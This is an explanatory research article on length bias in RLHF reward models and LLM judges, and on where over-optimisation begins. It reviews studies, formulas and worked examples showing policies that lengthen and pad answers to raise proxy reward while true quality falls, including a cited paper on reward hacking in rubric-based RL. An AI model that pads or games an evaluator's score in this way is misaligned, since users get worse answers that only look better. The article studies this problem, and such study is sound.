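# Linear and saturating length bias in reward models, and where over-optimisation begins

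## What are length bias and over-optimisation?

Length bias is the part of an automatic evaluator's score that depends on a response's length rather than its quality. Over-optimisation happens when developers push a language model so hard towards a high score that the real quality of its responses starts to fall. Both problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that uses people's judgements about which answers are better to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Nobody can read every response a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. "Judge" is a broader term that covers both reward models and language models that compare two answers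 on request.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Loose lips sink ships*. A user asks an assistant to use the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. Before any training against a reward model, the assistant gives one adequate sentence of 18 words. After training against an ordinary reward model, it gives two sentences totalling 31 words, mostly about car repairs, with the proverb added at the end. The problem has persisted in later models, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, still list the link between length and reward as a recurring flaw of learned rewards.

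### How comparisons become scores

The raw material for a reward model is a set of pairs. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The usual route from such choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for pairwise contests. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing y₁ over y₂ is

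P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, plus one extra layer that outputs a number. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

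This loss doesn't depend on why a response won, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that helps predict the winner. Length is one of the easiest such features to learn. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested reward models on a public set of Anthropic's comparisons in which the chosen response was the longer one 58% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore do better than chance on that set.

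The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy (a policy is a language model viewed as a rule for producing responses). A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a curve of score against length has no natural zero. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, such as how much higher a 300-token answer scores than a 200-token one (a token is a word or a piece of one).

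The size of the gaps between rewards does matter, though. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses alike and still produce different policies after optimisation. A length bonus that grows linearly and one that grows ever more slowly put all lengths in the same order, but optimising for them can produce quite different policies.

### Pushing the score up

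Optimisation starts from a reference policy, normally the model as it stands after fine-tuning on example answers. From there the optimised policy π drifts away from the reference policy π_ref, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far it has gone:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y from π, of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of sampling from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the natural logarithm of the subset's probability, so if one response in a hundred qualifies, the divergence is about 4.6 nats.

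A reward model is most trustworthy on text like the text it learned from, which is why developers usually put a price on drift. They maximise the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. The proxy reward is the learned score that stands in for quality, and β sets the price. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities sum to one. Every response keeps its reference probability, times the exponential of its reward divided by β. Take two responses that were equally likely to begin with and whose scores lie one point apart. With β at 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other; with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times. Optimisation pressure can therefore mean either the multiplier 1/β or the KL divergence that results from it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

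No one can sum over all possible responses, so training algorithms approach this optimum in steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between sampling responses and making several rounds of updates on them. PPO clips the objective so that moving a probability too far from its previous value brings no further gain. In RLHF the reward is typically the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, and a second network, the value function, supplies a baseline for each sample. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the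 loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues) rearranges the formula for the optimum so that β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability serves as the reward, and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then learns directly from the comparison pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Best-of-n needs no training of the policy at all. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for its KL divergence is

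KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from replacing each response with its rank u among all possible responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank u is uniform under the reference policy and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n samples. The logarithm of that density, averaged over winning responses, is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two samples give 0.19 nats, 64 give 3.2 and 1,000 give 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples, so best-of-n suits only modest amounts of optimisation.

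*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when every response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a repeat, which is normal for fairly long open-ended answers.

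Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A peak at a given number of nats under PPO is therefore not directly comparable with a peak at the same number under best-of-n.

### Three shapes of length bias

The most exact definition of length bias comes from work on automatic scores for machine translation. *Penalizing Length* (2025) defines the bias at length l as the average score of outputs of that length minus their true quality. It isolates this bias by comparing outputs of equal true quality, so that any trend in score with length is bias. A negative value means the evaluator underrates outputs of that length on average.

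For chatbot answers, true quality is much harder to hold constant. Longer answers often contain more, and sometimes the user has asked for detail. Zhao and colleagues concede that human preference may itself depend on length to some degree. A plot of reward against length therefore mixes deserved reward with length bias, so a correlation between reward and length does not by itself show a fault in the reward model. Zhao and colleagues measure length in tokens, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it in characters.

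Suppose we plot score against length for answers of equal quality. Under a linear length bias, the graph is a rising straight line, so going from 100 to 200 tokens raises the score exactly as much as going from 900 to 1,000. Under a saturating length bias, the graph starts out much the same but then flattens into a plateau, so the first extension still raises the score but the second adds almost nothing. The curve can also rise, flatten and then fall, in which case the score peaks at some length and extra tokens beyond it lower the score.

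The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to a reward model's scores rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and is much flatter after that, declining slightly in some cases.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is an example of this with learned rewards. As optimisation pressure grows, proxy reward keeps rising, while true reward, the quality one actually wants, first rises and then falls. The over-optimisation point is the pressure at which true reward starts to fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model learns from data too narrow for the tests it later faces. Over-optimisation comes from relying too much on an outside signal that only partly matches the goal. True reward can be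 measured only through a stand-in. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the truth in a synthetic experiment.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A 100-token answer leaves out half of what the user needs and has a true reward of 0. A 200-token answer is complete and has a true reward of 2. A 400-token answer contains the same facts plus repetition, which wastes the reader's time, and has a true reward of 1. The reward model gets the quality right but adds one point per 100 tokens, so the proxy rewards are 1, 4 and 5. Beyond 200 tokens the score keeps rising although the quality does not. Let the reference policy produce the three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum then gives these averages:

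| Multiplier 1/β | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.60 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 4.30 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 4.71 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 4.95 | 1.05 |

At first, the pressure mostly makes the incomplete answer less likely, which benefits users. Once that answer is nearly gone, further pressure can only shift probability from the complete answer to the padded one. True reward peaks at a multiplier of about 1, then falls towards the padded answer's true reward, which is 1. Proxy reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward model's scores would not notice the fall in true reward.

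An error in the reward need not produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent noise that is either normal or tightly bounded. Expected true reward then rises whenever proxy reward does, but more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. If they are rare enough (a "light-tailed" error), loosening the KL penalty can raise true reward arbitrarily high. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn enormous proxy reward but are no better than the model they started from. The error in the three-answer example is small and bounded, but it is not independent of quality. The answer with the largest undeserved bonus is also worse than its nearest rival, which is enough to create a peak.

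In the example, a length bonus that levels off can either remove the peak in true reward or make it come earlier, depending on how steeply the bonus rises and where it stops. If the bonus stops growing at 200 tokens, the padded answer scores 3 against the complete answer's 4, and true reward climbs towards 2 without ever falling. If the bonus rises twice as steeply and levels off only after 400 tokens, the peak arrives at about half the pressure. No published experiment appears to have varied the shape of the length bias alone and then located the peak, so any account of its effect has to combine measurements of real curves with derivations of what such curves would do.

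## Does the score keep rising with length or flatten?

Many papers report how strongly score correlates with length, but few report the shape of the relationship. The main evidence for flattening is a single fitted curve from 2025. Older measurements show how strong the effect of length can be, and newer ones show that some recent reward models give long answers lower scores.

### Strong correlations in early reward models

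Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that RLHF makes responses longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, each time starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, and people chose the winners. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, and the winner is the answer with more upvotes. RLCD contains chat responses that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, for example being told to be unhelpful when writing the losing response.

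The Pearson correlation between length and reward, computed across eight sampled responses to each prompt, averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. A correlation of 1 means that all the points lie on one rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear trend. Differences between prompts cannot explain these averages, because each correlation uses responses to a single prompt.

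The training data were much less skewed towards longer responses. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with 56% of the labels in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference in reward between the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data, to see how a modest imbalance leads to a strong correlation between length and reward. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. When it made a confident prediction, it usually gave the longer response the higher reward, even if the shorter one was labelled as better. Balancing the data by length brought the correlation close to zero on WebGPT and Stack, but only reduced it to 0.62 on RLCD.

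Training with PPO more than doubled the average response length on WebGPT, from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total reward gain came from improvement within bands, and the rest came from shifting responses into longer bands. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit.

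Their best-known experiment removed the reward model altogether and used a formula that depends only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

This reward climbs in a straight line until the response reaches L tokens, then falls at the same rate. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, then compared each trained model with the model before PPO:

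| Win rate against the model before PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain from ordinary RLHF. Extra length alone doesn't explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was longer on average than the output of length-only PPO but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it reaches the target length by writing more descriptive ones. They also warn that the simulated judges may themselves favour length. Because the length-only reward peaks at L, the experiment doesn't show what would happen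 under a bonus that keeps rising with length.

The correlations don't show whether the reward keeps rising or flattens either. If response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens, and the reward rises linearly up to 100 tokens and then stays constant, the correlation between length and reward is still 0.78, higher than any of the three that Singhal and colleagues measured. Their responses were also capped at 256 tokens, so their plots could not show a plateau beyond that length. Shen and colleagues plotted the rewards of 4,000 responses under a reward model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) comparisons, and also report a strong correlation rather than a curve.

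Even the direction of length bias depends on the training data. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons alone, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. This is not surprising, since refusals are short and usually harmless.

### A fitted curve that bends near 100 tokens

Zhao and colleagues directly examined the shape of the relationship between length and score. They first trained two ordinary reward models, based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on 30,000 of the HH comparisons. Both had a clear length bias. The Qwen-based model matched people's choice 81% of the time when they had chosen the longer response, but only 57% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. For the Gemma-based model, the figures were 81% and 48%.

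They then trained a much smaller network to predict the reward from only the response's length. This network first converts the length into a list of 32 numbers, using a method adapted from how language models encode a word's position. A residual network (one whose layers add adjustments to their input) processes this list, and a final layer turns the result into a single predicted reward. Training maximises |ρ(r, r̂)|, the absolute Pearson correlation between the actual rewards r and the predicted rewards r̂ in a batch. The reward model does not change during this stage.

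Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so the method might seem to assume a linear length bias. It doesn't, because the line in question relates predicted reward to actual reward. The predicted reward can be any function of length. Let m(l) be the average reward of responses with length l. For any candidate curve f(l),

corr(f, r) = corr(f, m) · sd(m)/sd(r),

where sd is the standard deviation. The last factor doesn't depend on f, so the correlation is largest when f matches m up to stretching and shifting. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the fitted curve is therefore the average reward at each length, on an arbitrary scale.

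At the start of training the curve is random. After 200 steps it rises almost linearly, bends at about 100 tokens and sometimes declines slightly, as described earlier. Zhao and colleagues kept this finding in the version they published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026.

The score flattens well within the range of ordinary answer lengths, so the flattening affects typical responses and not just a few very long ones. When picking the best of eight responses, the Qwen-based reward model chose answers averaging 148 tokens, and the Gemma-based model chose answers averaging 179.

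Because the curve's scale and offset are arbitrary, it shows where the bend is and the ratio between the slopes on either side, but not how many reward points each token adds. Without that number, we can't work out how much optimisation pressure it would take to push responses towards the plateau. The loss doesn't fix the curve's direction either, because flipping the curve upside down leaves the absolute correlation unchanged, so the direction has to come from the plotted rewards.

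The evidence also comes from only one family of dialogue data and from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no uncertainty for the position of the bend. A curve that rises more and more slowly, like a logarithm, could look much the same by eye. Like any plot of reward against length, this one includes deserved reward as well as length bias.

### Recent reward models can mark long answers down

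In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models. The oldest is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), score at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the better response.

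The main length test uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words, while keeping the answer. A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length had no effect, it would pass equally often with the concise and verbose versions.

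The first two columns of the table give the pass rates. The last two give the average correlation between reward and length among 64 responses to the same prompt, for GSM8K and for AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Correlation, GSM8K | Correlation, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.02 | 0.09 |
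| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance with concise solutions but passes 84% of the time with verbose ones, so its score must depend mostly on length. Even the concise solutions are well over 100 tokens long, so this model's reward still rises far beyond the bend that Zhao and colleagues found. The bend is therefore not a general property of reward models.

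The verbose version lowers the four recent models' pass rates by 7.5 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to efforts to remove the preference for long answers from the training data, which seem to have gone too far. As a result, these models more often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Two lengths aren't enough to show the shape of the curve, so the lower pass rates could come from a reward that falls steadily with length or from one that rises to a maximum and then declines. The rewriting also changes more than length. The final answer stays correct, but the added explanation may be repetitive or contain mistakes, which would partly justify a lower score.

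Length bias looks milder in the correlations than in the pass rates. The correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.13 in the recent models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the models that Singhal and colleagues trained. The prompts and sampled responses differ, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is large. However, length can still affect the reward when the correlation is near zero, because the reward may rise and then fall over the range of lengths in the sample.

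The same recent models look more biased when responses to different prompts are pooled. Across all the RewardBench 2 responses, Fein and colleagues found a correlation between reward and length of 0.27 to 0.47 for the recent models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These are Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the values, so any curve that always rises would score 1 however much it flattens. Pooling also mixes differences between prompts with the effect of length. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes rewards only within a prompt, so comparisons within a prompt are the better guide to what optimisation will favour.

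Fein and colleagues also took the average difference in a reward model's activations between verbose and concise solutions, then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. For AllenAI-Llama-8B this raised the pass rate on verbose solutions from 56% to 76%. For DeBERTa it lowered the rate from 84% to 47%, close to its rate on concise solutions. They call such a bias linear because one direction captures most of it, but this does not mean each extra token changes the reward by the same amount.

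The size of the correction varied with length differently across models. On RewardBench 2 responses, it grew roughly in proportion to length for Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it stayed small up to about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, and became substantial only beyond that. This is the opposite of saturation, since the effect of length gets stronger as responses get longer.

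### Other curves and where they bend

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses another method, LOWESS, to draw a curve of reward against length. For each response, LOWESS takes a fixed fraction of the dataset that is closest in length and fits a short straight line through the rewards, giving the nearest responses the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. A series of short lines can follow a bend, although Zhao and colleagues group LOWESS with methods that assume a linear relation. LOWESS also keeps the reward's own scale, which Zhao and colleagues' Pearson loss discards.

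Its curve, however, comes from responses to many different prompts. When Fein and colleagues subtracted such a curve from the rewards of their five models on AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but went from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt. A curve can therefore fit the whole dataset well and still miss how reward varies with length for a single prompt. The 100-token bend may have the same problem, because the small network that produced it also learned from batches that mixed prompts.

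*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and language-model judges across many languages, plots how often language models comparing two answers chose the longer one at each difference in length. The longer answer's win rate rises with the difference, stays near 60% when the difference is between 40 and 100 words, and declines when it is larger. Human judges favoured the longer answer slightly more than the language models did.

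This looks like saturation, because converting a linear length bias into win rates would not flatten them this much. Suppose two answers are equally good and a 40-word lead gives the longer one a 60% chance of winning. With a linear bias, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts about 73% for a 100-word lead, but the observed rate hardly moves. The decline at the end may come from the answers themselves. The researchers limited answers to 300 words, and they suspect that some of the long ones contained gibberish because the models they tested were weak in several languages.

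Measures that record only which answer is longer would have missed this pattern. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a metric that compares a judge's agreement with people across two groups of pairs, split by which answer is longer. The paper acknowledges that the metric treats small and large length differences alike, and it recommends also plotting agreement against the length difference. The 81% and 57% agreement rates for the Qwen-based reward model above have the same limitation.

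*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for training assistants, covers much longer answers. It examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, and the responses averaged about 1,300 tokens. The correlation between reward and length was 0.31, and the longest candidate won on 31% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The preferred responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. A saturating bias would produce a weak relation at this length, but a small linear bias could too.

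Judges that work through a checklist behave differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns credit for each required item it contains. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of these items. Length had essentially no relation to whether responses satisfied a second kind of item, which gives credit for leaving something out. These are correlations, and the paper does not claim that length caused the higher scores.

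*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) deliberately varied answer length by prompting two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen, and both models' scores rose too. The researchers used a single slope to adjust the scores of all ten models in the benchmark, which assumes that score rises linearly with length over this range. They caution that asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

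Much of the extra credit in these two cases may be deserved, because a longer answer can cover more checklist items. The number of items is fixed, so the credit for including them must level off once a response covers them all. The length at which that happens depends on the checklist and on how concisely the model writes, and there is no reason to expect it to be near 100 tokens.

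## Does the flattening come from the judge or from the responses?

Because a curve of average score against length includes deserved reward, a bend in it need not come from the judge. If quality and score use the same scale, then

average score at length l = average quality at length l + b(l),

where b(l) is the length bias. The slope of the curve is the slope of quality plus the slope of the bias, so a flat stretch means only that these two slopes add up to zero. The bend near 100 tokens could therefore come from a saturating length bias, from responses that stop getting better, or from a mixture of the two.

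### How an unbiased judge can produce a plateau

In an invented example, a user asks for five common reasons why a car won't start, and each reason takes 20 tokens to explain. Judge A gives one point per correct reason and nothing for length. It scores responses that repeat themselves harmlessly once they have covered all five reasons. Judge B also gives one point per correct reason, but adds a point for every 100 tokens. The long responses it scores contain mistakes that lower their quality by one point for every 100 tokens beyond the first 100.

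| Length in tokens | Quality, A's responses | Score from judge A | Quality, B's responses | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Both sets of scores rise up to 100 tokens and then stay flat. But judge A has no length bias, while judge B has a linear one that the falling quality hides. A policy that learned to pad its answers without making mistakes would keep raising its score with judge B but not with judge A.

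Many datasets also contain few long responses, which makes the curve unreliable at those lengths. If scores at a given length have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 400 responses has a standard error of 0.05, but the average of four has a standard error of 0.5. Errors on those few responses also add little to the total training loss, so a network can fit the whole dataset well and still get them wrong. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoLD* that a network trained to estimate length bias can saturate on text much longer than its training examples, and they add a linear penalty as a safeguard. Scarcity is unlikely to cause a bend at 100 tokens, where responses are plentiful, but it could affect the shape of the curve at much greater lengths.

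Generation limits can also flatten a curve. A 256-token limit, for example, cuts off every longer response, often mid-sentence. Unfinished answers deserve lower scores, so the average score can level off or dip near the limit even if the judge rewards length steadily.

Pooling scores across prompts can hide a length trend or create a false one. Suppose easy questions get answers of 50 to 100 tokens, hard ones get answers of 150 to 200, and the judge adds a point per 100 tokens. Within each group, scores rise by half a point. If the hard questions' answers are one point worse on average, both groups cover the same range of scores, and the pooled data show no overall rise with length. If the hard questions' answers are better on average, even an unbiased judge will appear to reward length. Subtracting a fitted curve from the rewards avoids these problems only under the assumption that quality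 is independent of length.

### Changing the length but not the content

A more direct approach is to lengthen a response, change nothing else and see how the score changes. But language models rarely change only what they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews, and it also corrected typos without being asked. The reward for one review full of typos rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the requested change should have had no effect.

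Their solution is to rewrite every response twice. To measure the effect of length on a long response, they have GPT-4o shorten it and then lengthen the result, and compare the two rewrites with each other. GPT-4o wrote both, so side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, should cancel out.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on a classifier that detects positive sentiment, which should hardly respond to length. They resampled a set of film reviews to make the long ones increasingly likely to be positive. As that likelihood rose, the simple difference in average score between long and short reviews grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several highly ranked reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of length bias were also much smaller than the simple differences. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of uncontrolled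 comparisons.

This conclusion depends on the rewriter making the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a rewriter has to invent something to lengthen a text and drop something to shorten it. The method also treats length as either longer or shorter, so it can't trace a curve.

Zheng and colleagues tested a different kind of judge, process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution separately. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more verbosely, without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

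These scores always lie between 0 and 1, because the model converts the gap between its raw outputs for "correct" and "incorrect" into a probability. That conversion can produce a plateau by itself. If the gap started at zero and grew by one for every 50 extra tokens, it would be linear in length, but the scores would flatten, going from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Ordinary reward models have no such ceiling, so the conversion can't explain the 100-token bend.

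### Padding and truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as judges on two kinds of pairs of answers. For the first kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded each answer with elaboration meant to add no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

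For the second kind of pair, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length, an average of 182 words. The longer answer is better in these pairs, so a judge that scores only length and a judge that scores only quality should both choose it. The two judges should differ on the padded pairs.

| Judge | Bias towards longer answer, basic prompt | The same, with reasoning and a rubric | Chose complete over truncated answer, basic prompt |
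|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. All five nearly always recognised the complete answer, so the three with a length bias were also judging content. Claude's preference was a net margin of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. Claude favoured the longer answer instead when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness. The bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

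The padding was less controlled than the design suggests. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever answer was longer as the long one, but the longer originals had not been padded, so the result for those pairs may reflect differences in content.

Even perfect padding wouldn't show whether the bias is linear or flattens, because a straight line and a flattening curve can both pass through the same two points. The truncated pairs can't provide a third point at 485 words, because the judge's preference there also reflects the value of the missing content.

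### When longer answers contain more information

Some of the reward for length may be deserved. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that judges favour long answers mainly because they contain more information. They treat a response's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the response is to the judge, which depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is how much information the response contains, and it tends to grow with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of varied content given the prompt.

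One of their tests separates length from information. They repeated each GPT-4 answer so that it appeared three times in a row, which tripled the length but left the entropy unchanged. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tripled answers won fewer than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. They did far better with the much smaller Llama3-8B as the judge, so it appears to reward length itself. Answers full of unrelated details also lost heavily under GPT-4, although their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers.

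Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. In nine of them, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. Flattening would produce this pattern, but the two increases in length may also have been unequal, and the answers differed in content.

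Another of their experiments is a better test of whether flattening occurs because information runs out. GPT-4 answered each of 805 instructions five times, each time within a different 200-word range. A GPT-4 judge then compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. The table adds the logarithm of the odds of winning, which approximates the difference in Bradley-Terry score and removes the flattening caused by the 100% ceiling on win rates.

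| Average words | Win rate | Log-odds of winning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | −1.34 | 364 |
| 355 | 47.3% | −0.11 | 414 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 0.51 | 435 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 0.91 | 447 |
| 913 | 67.0% | 0.71 | 456 |

The information account fits well up to 708 words. Entropy and the log-odds both rise more and more slowly, with the log-odds gaining 0.24, 0.30 and 0.31 per ten units of entropy over the first three steps. The account fails between 708 and 913 words, where entropy rises by another nine units but the log-odds fall by 0.20. A shortage of new information could explain a plateau, but not this decline.

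Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with their definition of desirability as independent of length. They also didn't measure desirability separately at each length, so their explanation could fit almost any win rate.

The slower rise up to 708 words could also come from a judge that rewards only the logarithm of length. Over the same three steps, the log-odds increase by 0.96, 1.02 and 1.00 for each doubling of length, so this explanation fits the data at least as well. Because longer answers were also more informative, the experiment can't distinguish a judge that rewards information from one whose length bias grows ever more slowly. In either case, the GPT-4 judge's preference keeps growing up to about 700 words, far beyond the 100-token bend.

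People also preferred longer answers. In a study with 25 participants, the participants chose GPT-4's concise answers over its ordinary ones 11% of the time, while the GPT-4 judge did so 16% of the time. Treating the judge's whole preference for length as bias would mean dismissing a preference that the participants held more strongly.

The answers in the five ranges also form a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which compares each test answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word range. If two answers are equally long, b(l) cancels out, whatever its shape. Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to examine DPO, which tends to lengthen responses. For a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average length from 184 to 267 words. It raised the win rate by 8.3 percentage points against the usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against length-matched ones, so most of the gain remained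 after length matching. The matching is only approximate, because a 40-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one. That range includes the 100-token bend, where even a small difference in length could matter.

### When the value of length depends on the question

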